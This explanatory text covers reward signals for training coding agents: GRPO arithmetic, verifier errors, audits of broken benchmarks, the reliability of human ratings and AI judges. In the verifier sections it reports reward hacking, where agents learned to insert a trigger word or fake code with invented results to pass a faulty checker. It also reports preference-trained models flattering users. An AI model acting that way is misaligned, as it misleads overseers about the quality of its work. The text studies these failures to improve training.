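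Suppose variant A makes eight attempts at one bug and three of the patches pass. The mean reward is 3/8 = 0.375, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.375 \times 0.625}$, or about 0.484. Each passing attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484 = +1.29, and each failing attempt has (0 − 0.375)/0.484 = −0.77. GRPO then changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta = \frac{\alpha}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} A_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

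where $x$ is the bug report, $y_i$ is everything the agent wrote in attempt $i$, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The three passing attempts become more likely and the five failing ones less likely. In practice a clipping rule limits how far one batch of attempts can move the policy, and many versions add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model.

| Passes out of 8 | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
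|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none passed | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.484 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none failed |

When all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy doesn't change. (The formula would divide zero by zero here, so implementations add a tiny constant to $s$.) If an agent passes with probability $c$, all eight attempts have the same outcome with probability $c^8 + (1-c)^8$, which is about 2% for an agent that passes 37.5% of the time and 66% for one that passes 5% of the time. Most of the computation on a task that is far too hard is therefore wasted. Some versions of GRPO filter out groups with identical rewards, as Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors.

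Dividing by the standard deviation removes units, which is convenient for measures such as profit or speed, but one extreme value can make the differences among the others tiny. If four attempts at selling earn £10, £20, £30 and £940, their advantages are −0.60, −0.58, −0.55 and +1.73. The agent learns a lot from the one large sale, which may have been luck, and almost nothing from the difference between £10 and £30.

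The firm can rank its twenty variants by raw pass rate as long as they all attempt the same tasks, but, as with COACH, it can't rank them by advantage.

### Which step mattered?

GRPO gives every action in an attempt the same advantage. Suppose one of the passing attempts took 50 actions, in which the agent deleted a configuration file, restored it and then fixed the bug. The deletion and the fix both get +1.29. If the agent in a failing attempt found the faulty line at once but mistyped the last edit, finding the line still gets −0.77.

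Repeated attempts partly solve this problem. If all three passing attempts and only one failing attempt included reproducing the bug, that step's total over the group is 3 × 1.29 − 0.77 = +3.10. But the total reflects only which steps accompany success. A step included in all eight attempts gets a total of zero even if no patch could pass without it, and training reinforces a useless habit that happens to be common in passing attempts. Identifying which steps cause success takes many more attempts, or rewards for individual steps, which introduce their own errors.

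### Partial credit for a small search agent

The form of the reward affects how often a model can learn from a group of attempts at the same question. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) tested whether this matters for a small model. They trained Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has 0.8 billion parameters, to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The questions came from the MuSiQue dataset, and answering each one requires linking two to four facts. For each question, GRPO compared a group of five attempts.

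The study used three rewards. The first was exact match. The second was token-F1, which gives partial credit for shared words. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the agent's words that are in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that the agent gave). The third was token-F1, except that a well-formed attempt whose answer shared no words with the reference received 0.1 instead of 0.

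An invented example shows the difference. The reference is "University of Oxford", and the five attempts produce the answers below.

| Answer | Exact match | Advantage | Token-F1 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford University | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | +1.21 |
| University of Cambridge | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | +0.82 |
| Oxford | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | +0.32 |
| Cambridge | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.17 |
| (no answer) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.17 |

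With exact match, the agent learns nothing from this group of answers. Token-F1 gives partial credit, so the agent learns to prefer "Oxford University", but it also learns to prefer "University of Cambridge" to "Oxford", because the wrong answer shares more words with the reference.

Jayadas and colleagues trained three runs with each reward, using different random seeds, for nine runs in all. They scored the agents by exact match on seven sets of questions, six of which were not used in training. The untrained model scored 0.092. Within the first 180 training steps, the most that all nine runs completed, the best checkpoints averaged 0.271 with exact match, 0.305 with token-F1 and 0.307 with token-F1 and the minimum. Exact match scored lowest with every seed, even though it was the only reward identical to the final measure. The best single run, trained on token-F1 alone, reached 0.352 by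 step 310.

Much of the gap came from unfinished attempts. On questions that needed several facts, agents trained on exact match failed to finish 22.8% of their attempts, compared with 12.7% for token-F1 and 5.0% for the minimum. Among finished attempts with two searches, the exact-match agents were the most accurate by a small margin. Their higher rate of unfinished attempts makes sense because exact match gives 0 for both a wrong answer and no answer, whereas token-F1 often gives some reward for trying.

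The evidence is suggestive but thin. If the choice of reward made no difference, exact match would come last with all three seeds by chance 1 time in 27, and any one of the rewards would do so 1 time in 9. When the full length of each run was counted, exact match came last with only two of the three seeds, so it may just learn more slowly. The researchers also picked each run's best checkpoint using the same questions they reported results on, and they didn't record how often groups had equal rewards, which would have tested the explanation directly. They cite an earlier study of larger models that found the reverse, because agents trained on token-F1 stopped giving answers.

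### The verifier as a measuring instrument

So far the verifier has made no mistakes. Real verifiers pass some wrong answers and fail some right ones. Let $a$ be the false-pass rate, the chance that a wrong answer passes, and $b$ the false-fail rate, the chance that a correct answer fails. If the agent is correct with probability $c$ and a pass earns 1, it can earn the reward in two ways. It is correct and the verifier passes it, with probability $c(1-b)$, or it is wrong and the verifier passes it anyway, with probability $(1-c)a$. Adding them gives the expected reward:

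$$\mathbb{E}[r] = c(1-b) + (1-c)a = a + (1 - a - b)\,c$$

With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.2$, the expected reward is $0.1 + 0.7c$, which ranges from 0.1 for an agent that is never correct to 0.8 for one that is always correct. Two agents that are correct 30% and 60% of the time average 0.31 and 0.52. The better agent's lead shrinks from 0.30 to 0.21, so the firm needs about twice as many tasks to detect the difference. If the firm knows both error rates, it can calculate an agent's true rate of correct answers from its pass rate. For example, a pass rate of 0.52 gives a true rate of (0.52 − 0.1)/0.7 = 0.6.

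The expected reward ranks agents correctly whenever $a + b$ is below 1 and the verifier's errors depend only on whether an answer is correct. At $a + b = 1$ the expected reward is the same for every agent, and above 1 it is higher for worse agents. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same threshold applies to GRPO. On average, the advantage of a correct attempt exceeds that of a wrong one by $(1-a-b)/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. In the example with three passes in eight, this gap is 2.07 with a perfect verifier. For an agent with the same 37.5% chance of being correct, error rates of $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.2$ reduce the expected gap to about 1.46, so training still goes in the right direction, but more slowly. In the paper's experiments on Python programs, accuracy rose when $1-a-b$ was positive and fell when it was negative.

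Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, added random errors to unit-test rewards while training Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, then scored the trained model with the correct tests. When they reversed every test result for a whole group of attempts with a probability of up to 20%, the average score stayed within 1 point of the 89.0% from clean training, although the margin of error was wider than 1 point. At 40%, the score fell substantially. Reversing results for single attempts did more damage. At 10% noise, the best score was 86.4%, compared with 89.1% when whole groups were reversed, though some of these settings had only two runs. This is likely because rewards are compared within a group. If all eight attempts fail and one is wrongly marked as a pass, that attempt gets an advantage of +2.65, but if all eight are marked as passes, their rewards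 are equal and provide no training signal.

Random errors can do more harm than this. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of questions had reversed rewards, even though $1 - a - b$ was still 0.4. Nearly all of the training studies in their survey used Qwen models, so the tolerance for errors in the other experiments may be partly due to those models.

### When errors depend on the answer

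Suppose variant X is correct 60% of the time and the verifier has the error rates above, so X's average reward is 0.52. Variant Y is correct only 40% of the time, but its writing style leads the verifier to accept half of its wrong answers. Its average reward is 0.5 + (1 − 0.5 − 0.2) × 0.4 = 0.62. Y therefore scores higher than X despite being correct less often, even though $a + b$ is below 1 for both.

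Training can raise the false-pass rate even for a single agent, because the agent learns whatever style the verifier passes. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, demonstrated this with sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where they could build a perfect verifier and then add specific faults. When the verifier failed correct answers in a particular format, the agent learned to avoid that format and ended up about as accurate as it did with the perfect verifier. When the verifier passed answers that were only close, nearly every attempt passed by about step 50, and learning stalled because attempts in the same group no longer differed in reward.

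Gupta and Joshi found that when a verifier passed any response containing a chosen word, the effect depended on the word. When the word was "Certainly", the agent put it in front of mostly sound arithmetic, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% with a clean verifier. When the word was "python", the agent wrote imitation code followed by an invented result, and accuracy fell to 0.6%. The false-pass rate can be very low when training starts, so checking the verifier only once beforehand gives little protection.

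The reward curve may not reveal the problem either. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that what developers observe during training is in general not enough to detect the errors a verifier accepts, so they also need some independent audits of the answers. For the firm, that means having someone check a sample of passing patches throughout training and estimating $a$ and $b$ separately for each variant.

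Some systematic faults do not grow in this way. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied the false passes of an existing unit-test suite and found that training did not amplify them in any of three model families. Still, close to half of the reward that leaked through the weak tests went to programs with real bugs.

### Cheap verifiers

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, 2026) tested verifier errors that arise naturally. Their verifiers were language models that checked answers to medical, legal and financial questions against lists of weighted criteria, so the rewards were closer to ratings than to measured results. The team screened 52 models and chose 12 to supply training rewards for Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Three expensive models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) served as the reference for both the verifiers'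 accuracy and the trained agents' performance.

The table gives some of the results for the 8-billion-parameter model on hard medical questions. Agreement is the F1 score of the verifier's verdicts against the reference.

| Verifier used in training | Agreement | Score of the trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.34 |
| GPT oss 20B | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.76 | 0.08 |
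| Grok 4.20 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.54 | 0.21 |
| No training | – | 0.16 |

As verifiers, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B agreed with the reference equally often, but one doubled the agent's score and the other halved it. The researchers could not explain the failure. The general mismatch between a verifier's agreement with the reference and its effect on the agent's score probably comes partly from GRPO, which uses only the differences between attempts at one question. Overscoring every attempt by the same amount therefore does no harm, but a verifier that is right on most criteria can still rank the attempts wrongly.

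Grading 1,000 medical tasks cost an estimated $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B and $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6. Across all three fields, agents trained with Gemma 4 26B scored an average of 1 point lower than those trained with the best verifier tested in each setting. But Plesner and colleagues picked Gemma after seeing the results, did not run controlled repeats with different seeds, and never trained an agent with one of the three reference models. The study supports trying cheap verifiers in a short training run, but not choosing one by its agreement score. A weak verifier can ruin training; the smallest agent trained with LFM2 24B ended up writing responses about one token long.

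### How often are the tests wrong?

Measured error rates vary widely with the kind of verifier. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, Gupta and Joshi report that a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. If those errors were independent of other features, $1-a-b$, where $a$ and $b$ are the two error rates, would be about 0.90 for the rule-based checker and 0.50 for the model. Error rates also vary with configuration. Four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same correct answers written in equivalent forms.

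For coding agents, the best evidence of faulty tests comes from OpenAI's audits of two public benchmarks, which take their tasks and tests from the history of real software projects. One of them, SWE-bench Verified, contains 500 tasks that engineers had already screened for fairness. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these had tests that reject correct solutions, according to The Decoder's report *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, but about 16% of the 500 tasks would be faulty even if the other 362 were sound.

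OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, and then audited its 731 public tasks as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents that could run the code investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). In the other, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task, and 249 (34.1%) were found to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true share may be higher.

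Most of the faults cause false fails: tests that insist on details the task never mentioned, instructions that omit a requirement, and instructions that contradict the tests. Tests that check too little cause false passes. The engineers named these as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks and the first route in 4.1%. (Whether a project's maintainers would accept a patch that passes sound tests is a separate question.)

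If developers used such tasks for training, a test that no attempt could pass would waste computation but would not mislead the agent, because all eight attempts would fail and receive the same reward. A test that one attempt passes by luck, for example by choosing the function name that a hidden test requires, would do more harm. GRPO would give that attempt an advantage of +2.65 and push the agent away from the other seven patches, which may have been just as good.

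Agents pass some broken tasks. The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro had reached 80.3%, but only 72.6% of the tasks were sound by the lower count of broken tasks. The best model must therefore have passed broken tasks making up at least 7.7% of the benchmark, or at least 14.4% by the engineers' count. Tests that check too little could explain some of those passes, but probably not all of them on either set of labels.

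## How reliable are human ratings of agents?

A faulty test usually gives a patch the same wrong result every time, but people are less consistent. Two reviewers may grade the same patch differently, and one reviewer may grade it differently a week later. Asking several people to rate each patch removes some, but not all, of this error.

### What averaging removes

A simple model writes the grade $x_{ij}$ that reviewer $j$ gives to patch $i$ as a sum:

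$$x_{ij} = q_i + s_i + e_{ij}$$

where $q_i$ is the patch's true quality, $s_i$ is the shared error that every reviewer makes about that patch, and $e_{ij}$ is the individual reviewer's error. Suppose a patch deserves a 3, but its tidy comments lead everyone to overrate it by 1, and a tired reviewer takes off 2. That reviewer gives it a 2. With a hundred reviewers, the tired and the cheerful ones roughly cancel out and the mean approaches 4, which is still a point too high.

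Reliability is the share of the variance in ratings that reflects real differences in quality. If the three parts are independent, with variances $\sigma_q^2$, $\sigma_s^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$, the mean of $m$ reviewers' grades has a reliability of

$$\rho_m = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_s^2 + \sigma_e^2/m}$$

Only the last term shrinks as the firm adds reviewers. With variances of 1, 0.25 and 1, reliability is 1/2.25 = 0.44 with one reviewer and 1/1.35 = 0.74 with ten. It stays below 1/1.25 = 0.80 however many reviewers the firm adds.

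| Reviewers per patch | Reliability of their mean grade | Correlation between two such panels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.79 | 0.99 |

The firm can't measure reliability directly, because it doesn't know the true quality of the patches. It can measure how well reviewers agree, but shared errors raise agreement just as real differences in quality do. In this example, the grades from two panels of ten reviewers would correlate at 0.93, which looks excellent, even though about a quarter of the variance in those grades has nothing to do with quality.

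Reliability also depends on how much the agents differ in quality. If selection reduces the variance in quality among the twenty variants from 1 to 0.25, one reviewer's reliability drops from 0.44 to 0.17, even though the reviewer is as careful as before.

A reviewer's individual error includes lasting effects, such as a dislike of long functions, and passing ones, such as tiredness. If the lasting effects account for 0.6 of the individual error's variance of 1, two grades of the same work by the same reviewer correlate at (1 + 0.25 + 0.6)/2.25 = 0.82, compared with 0.56 for two different reviewers. High agreement between a reviewer's first and second grades therefore shows that the reviewer is consistent, but the reviewer may be repeating the same mistakes.

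### How far people agree about AI output

Two reviewers who approve almost everything will agree on most patches by chance. Researchers therefore usually report a statistic that corrects for this, such as Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of items on which two raters agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Fleiss's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha do much the same for larger groups. All three are 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.

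In *Trace2Eval* (2026), two people independently graded 56 pieces of coding agents' work from 0 to 2 on eleven criteria. Their agreement beyond chance (kappa) averaged 0.34, weighted by the importance of each criterion. It was 0.62 for whether the code ran, 0.30 for whether it did what the user had asked, 0.07 for robustness and 0.00 for readability.

People can have a kappa of zero without guessing. If two reviewers each approve 95 of 100 patches and never reject the same one, they agree on 90% of patches, but their kappa is slightly below zero. Something similar may have happened with readability, where both people stayed within one grade of the final reference grade. Even so, an agent can learn little from grades that hardly vary or vary only by chance.

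A third person set the reference grades after reviewing the work and the first two graders' grades and reasons. On richness of features, the first two graded an average of 0.70 points lower than the third, on a scale that spans only 2 points. They also agreed more with each other (0.29) than with the reference (0.12). We can't tell from the agreement figures whether the first two shared an error or the third had an unusual view.

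Agreement varies similarly in other fields. Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026), in *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, asked five experts to grade 30 outputs of an agent that AstraZeneca uses. Their agreement (Fleiss's kappa) was 0.63 for completeness but only 0.12 to 0.27 for relevance, clarity of structure and staying within scope. In *MedTutor* (2026), two radiologists reached an alpha of 0.66 on textbook summaries and 0.05 on multiple-choice questions. People seem to agree more when they can check a criterion against something definite, such as a list of required contents or a program that either runs or crashes.

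There are exceptions. Experts who ranked AI-written counselling dialogues for *Graph2Counsel* (2026) reached an alpha of about 0.70 on most qualities, even authenticity and the counsellor's competence. Ranking may have helped, because the experts didn't have to decide what a 4 for authenticity means. The nine raters in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) had a mean pairwise correlation of 0.967 on 300 responses. The average of nine such raters has a reliability of 9 × 0.967/(1 + 8 × 0.967) = 0.996, which matches the published figure for the panel. As with the panels in the table, this figure measures how stable the average is, not whether it is right.

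People also disagree with themselves. When Granqvist and colleagues showed their experts five of the outputs twice, the experts gave the same grade 82% of the time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of responses to their own past questions and repeated the task three days later. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. The rate was 74% for responses they had first called much better and 59% for those called slightly better. Some people probably switched from a preference to a tie, which counted as a failure to repeat. Still, differences in taste between people can't explain the changes, because each person was the only judge of the responses to their own questions.

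### The record on human workers

Employers have rated people for much longer than anyone has rated agents. Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt (1996) combined earlier studies in *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings* and found that two supervisors' ratings of the same worker's overall performance had an average reliability of 0.52. Colleagues appeared to agree with each other less than supervisors did. For every aspect of performance, raters agreed more with their own earlier ratings than with other raters, as the model above predicts if each rater has lasting errors of their own.

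Scullen, Mount and Goff (2000), in *Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings*, estimated how much of a rating comes from the rater, using two data sets of 2,350 and 2,142 managers. Two bosses, two peers and two subordinates rated each manager on three aspects of performance, and the managers rated themselves on the same three aspects.

| Source of variance | First data set | Second data set |
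|---|---|---|
| The rater's individual tendencies | 62% | 53% |
| The manager's performance | 21% | 25% |
| Random error | 11% | 18% |

More than half of the variance therefore reflected who gave the rating, and about a quarter or less reflected the manager's performance. If the rest of the variance were all error specific to each rater, averaging seven such ratings would raise reliability to 0.65–0.70.

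These percentages may not carry over to agents. A boss rates months of remembered behaviour by someone they know, whereas a reviewer rates a patch they can look at while judging it, written by an agent they have no relationship with. Both differences are reasons to expect ratings of agents to be more accurate, but the same kinds of error occur in both settings.

### Strict reviewers and shifting standards

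Some raters are stricter than others. Granqvist and colleagues had five experts grade the same 30 outputs with the same definition in view. Individual experts marked between 1 and 13 of the outputs as falling short of the agent's proper scope. Granqvist and colleagues traced the disagreement mainly to different readings of the definition.

A reviewer's strictness does little harm if that reviewer grades every variant, because it lowers all the grades alike, but it becomes a problem when the firm divides the work among reviewers. Suppose reviewer P gives variant A's patch a 4 and variant B's patch a 3, while reviewer Q gives the same patch from B a 2 and variant C's patch a 3. A beats C on the raw grades. But Q graded B's patch a point lower than P did, and adding that point to Q's grade for C raises it to 4, level with A.

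A model of rater severity does this for all the grades at once by adding a term $c_j$ for each reviewer's usual strictness or generosity. It works only if reviewers share some patches, since otherwise a strict reviewer and a bad variant can't be told apart. One shared patch is not enough, because the estimate is noisy. If each reviewer's remaining error has a variance of 1, the estimated gap between two reviewers has a variance of $2/k$ after $k$ shared patches, so even with 20 of them the estimate is typically off by about 0.3 points. The firm could instead subtract each reviewer's mean grade, but only if it assigns patches at random. If Q reviews the worst variants, subtracting Q's mean hides how bad they are.

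Severity models usually treat strictness as fixed, but people's standards shift with the work they have recently seen, as the feedback on the virtual dog did. The firm can detect this by mixing old patches into new batches. If ten patches from January averaged 2.8 then and average 3.3 when the same reviewer grades them again in June, the reviewer has become about half a point more generous, and the firm can correct June's grades accordingly. The firm needs to compare averages because a single repeated grade is too coarse to show a shift this small. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the similarity of pairs of responses on a five-point scale, and after a long delay every repeated rating was within one point of the original, a margin that could easily mask a half-point drift.

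Anchored scales, which describe in words what each grade means, are meant to keep raters' standards consistent. They probably help, but *Trace2Eval* used them and its annotators still disagreed about robustness. Neither *Trace2Eval* nor Granqvist and colleagues tested the same raters without written definitions, so their results don't show how much the definitions helped. Reviewers are likely to disagree less over an anchor such as "returns an error message for each invalid input listed in the task" than over "handles errors adequately", because they differ about what is adequate.

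### Inflation

Raters can also become more lenient over time. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2022) found that buyers' average ratings of sellers rose substantially in five online marketplaces. Better service could explain some of the rise, but an earlier working paper, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (Filippas and Horton), attributed at least 35–45% of the increase in one marketplace to lower standards.

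The working paper's explanation for rating inflation is that raters don't want to harm the people they rate. If most sellers have five stars, a four-star rating can cost a seller business, so a mildly disappointed buyer gives five. This raises the average further, which makes a four-star rating even more harmful. In a natural test the paper describes, raters were candid while a marketplace kept a new feedback system private, but ratings began to inflate once it made the feedback public.

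Reviewers have less reason to spare a coding agent's feelings than a person's. They may still feel pressure to grade leniently if they know the engineer who built variant A, or if low grades could end a project. Keeping individual grades private from the builders is an easy precaution.

Inflation damages training data in two ways. If the firm pools grades from different years, newer agents look better than older ones that did equally good work. Repeating old items can correct this. Also, once most grades reach the top of the scale, they no longer distinguish good work from excellent work. In the human grades of summaries that *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) examined, 89% of consistency scores and 88% of fluency scores were 5 out of 5. Perhaps most of the summaries deserved it, but these grades could hardly help anyone choose between two good summarisers. Fixing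 this requires a longer scale or pairwise comparisons among the top-rated work.

### Halo

The halo effect occurs when a general impression influences grades on separate criteria. A reviewer who dislikes a patch's formatting may also mark it down for correctness without finding a bug.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested for a halo effect by sometimes showing crowdworkers a response that the same model had written to a different prompt. These mismatched responses were irrelevant, but they should have been no more likely to contain factual errors or contradict themselves, and raters were told to judge facts regardless of the request. Raters still reported more of both problems. They did not mark the mismatched responses down for repetition or formatting, which are easier to see, so the halo mainly affected criteria that took effort to check.

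When halo is strong, a reviewer's grades on five attributes mostly follow one overall impression, so together they provide little more information than a single grade. The large rater effect that Scullen and colleagues found includes this kind of error, because it covers whatever one rater's grades on different aspects share with each other but not with other raters' grades.

One remedy is to give each criterion to a different person, so that an impression formed while judging style can't affect the grade for correctness. Hosking and colleagues used separate groups for overall quality and for specific errors. They also found that people who had just checked a response for listed errors gave overall grades that followed those errors more closely, so the order of questions on a form can change the grades.

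### Length and confidence

Hosking and colleagues found that longer responses got higher overall grades until repetition became a problem. Longer answers may contain more useful information, so this doesn't prove bias. The firm could test for bias by asking reviewers to grade the same patch with and without a long explanation that adds nothing. If the padded version gets higher grades, the firm can hide explanations during grading or subtract the average effect of padding from the grades. Adjusting for the entire correlation between length and grades would also penalise patches that are long because the bug needed a long fix.

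The evidence on confident tone is stronger because Hosking and colleagues varied the tone deliberately. They gave language models hidden instructions to answer cautiously or assertively, and one group of crowdworkers marked the errors. The researchers then checked a smaller sample carefully themselves. Leaving out refusals, the shares of responses with factual errors were:

| Instruction to the model | According to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
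|---|---|---|
| Answer cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Answer assertively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers thought the assertive responses were the most accurate, while the researchers found them the least accurate. With about 60 checked responses for each instruction, the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is only two or three responses. The gap between crowdworkers and researchers is far too large to be explained by a few responses, though the researchers knew what they were testing and so were not strictly neutral.

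In a similar experiment, crowdworkers agreed fairly well about factual errors, scoring 0.64 on Gwet's AC1, another measure of agreement that corrects for chance. They could agree while missing most of the errors because they missed the same ones. This is the shared error in the model above, and hiring more crowdworkers would not have reduced it. To address it, the firm can have experts examine a random sample of responses in each style and estimate how far ordinary ratings overstate the accuracy of confident responses.

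### Agreeing with the rater

Reviewers may judge an answer by what they already believe. Suppose a reviewer believes a bug is in the parser, the code that reads the input, when it is in the database. The reviewer will find a patch to the parser sensible and think the correct patch is a mistake. If all the reviewers hold the same false belief, averaging their ratings doesn't help either.

Hosking and colleagues cite Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2023), who found that training language models on people's preferences can lead the models to agree with the user instead of being truthful. This finding is about the result of training and doesn't show how many points a single rater adds for agreement. The firm could measure that by asking reviewers for their diagnosis before they see any patch, then comparing their grades for correct patches that match the diagnosis with their grades for correct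 patches that don't.

It also helps if someone other than the bug report's writer grades the patch, because an agent can infer the writer's beliefs from the report but has no such evidence about an unknown reviewer.

### Work that is too hard to check

Many of these errors get worse when checking takes time or skill that the rater lacks, because the rater relies on whatever is easy to see. Hosking and colleagues paid crowdworkers £0.60 to mark the errors in each pair of responses and asked them to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. At the study's typical rate of about £13 an hour, £0.60 pays for less than three minutes to read both responses and check them for every kind of error on the list.

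More time and expertise help, but they don't guarantee agreement. *GDPval* (2025) had professionals compare pieces of work from their own occupations without knowing whether a person or a model had produced them. Comparisons took over an hour on average, and the experts agreed 71% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had chosen at random.

Long agent runs are also hard to rate consistently. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026), three people marked when someone should step in while an autonomous agent was working. Their agreement was barely above chance (alpha = 0.047). They also used the labels differently. Where one person would have asked the agent to clarify, another would have told it to reflect, and one never used the "pause" label. Training an agent on one of these people's labels would teach it that person's habits.

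Giving raters a smaller question can make checking easier. In *Counsel* (2026), people assessed judgements that AI models had made about agents' runs, and their agreement reached an alpha of about 0.78. Checking a claim that the agent skipped a step is easier than finding the skipped step in a long record. However, a persuasive but mistaken critique could mislead every rater in the same way, which would raise agreement and lower accuracy. The firm should therefore include some runs with known errors that the critique misses and see whether raters still find them.

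### When disagreement is about values

Raters sometimes want different things, so an output has no single true quality, but the error model treats all disagreement as noise around one. Suppose 60% of a coding agent's users want thorough repairs and 40% want the smallest possible change. A patch that rewrites the module gets a 5 from the first group and a 1 from the second, for a mean of 3.4. A moderate patch gets a 3 from everyone. Training on mean grades favours the rewrite, even though 40% of users prefer the moderate patch. Adding more raters would make the estimate of the mean more precise, but it wouldn't make the mean a better training target.

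Repeated ratings can help identify such cases. If two reviewers disagree but each gives the same grades a month later, their disagreement is not due to passing moods. They may still have read the instructions differently, as Granqvist and colleagues' experts did, or one of them may have missed a bug. The firm can clarify the instructions, show both reviewers the same evidence and ask again. Any remaining disagreement is more likely to reflect a difference in what the reviewers want.

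Lance and colleagues (2008) make a version of this argument about employees in *Rater source factors represent important subcomponents of the criterion construct space*. They argue that groups of raters, such as bosses and subordinates, may have different but equally valid views of a person's work, so differences between the groups should not count as bias. That seems right, but it explains only a small part of the disagreement among raters. In the data of Scullen and colleagues, group effects were small for bosses and subordinates and absent for peers, while differences between individual raters were large.

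Whether an AI assistant should use what it remembers about someone seems to be a matter of preference. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* compared responses written with and without such memories. When the model had ordinary instructions about using them, people preferred the response with memories in 38.7% of comparisons and the one without in 41.9%. The totals are close, but people had a preference in about four in five comparisons. Some of the split is inconsistency, given how often people changed their minds after three days, and some depends on the question asked. Still, a single rule for everyone would leave many users with the response they liked less.

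The firm could keep the two groups' grades separate and train some agents in the population for thorough repairs and others for small changes. If it can release only one agent, it has to decide how much weight to give each group's preferences. With jury learning, which Hosking and colleagues mention as a possible remedy, developers specify whose judgements a model should represent and in what proportions. If the firm simply averages all the ratings, the group that supplied more of them gets more weight by default.

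## Are ratings given by AI models more reliable?

The firm could give its reviewer's job to a judge model, an AI model that rates or compares the work of agents. A judge model doesn't get tired, and it usually gives the same patch the same grade twice. But consistent grades can still be wrong, because a judge can repeat the same mistake every time.

The use of AI models as judges goes back to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, by Lianmin Zheng and colleagues (2023). *Testing the Testers* (2025) reports that in their tests GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81% of the time. Zheng and colleagues also found that AI judges favoured long answers, answers in certain positions and their own output. Researchers have since measured these biases in newer judges.

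### From instruction to score

To grade variant A's patch, a program sends the judge an instruction ("grade this patch from 1 to 5"), the bug report, the patch and usually a rubric, which is a list of criteria. The rubric in *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) covered accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning. The instruction often tells the judge to write out its reasoning first. The judge then writes its score in a fixed format the program can read. *When AIs Judge AIs* (Yu, 2025), a survey of the field, describes two other set-ups, in which the judge picks the better of two outputs or goes through a checklist.

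The program can also average the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. If the judge has a 60% chance of writing "4" and a 40% chance of writing "5", it will usually write 4, but its expected grade is 4.4. This gives the firm a finer scale at no extra cost, provided the model's supplier reveals the probabilities.

The firm can also give the judge a reference answer, such as the patch that the project's maintainers accepted, or let the judge use tools. If the judge runs the tests before grading, its rating partly measures performance.

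An AI judge's written reasoning doesn't prove that its score is sound. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared AI judges' critiques with human critiques of the same responses. Even when they preferred the right response, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a flawed critique 26% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 34%. With only two responses to choose from, a judge can easily be right for the wrong reason. These rates may be somewhat too high, because a critique counted as flawed if it differed too much from the human one, and a judge may notice a real fault that the person missed.

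### Repeatability and accuracy

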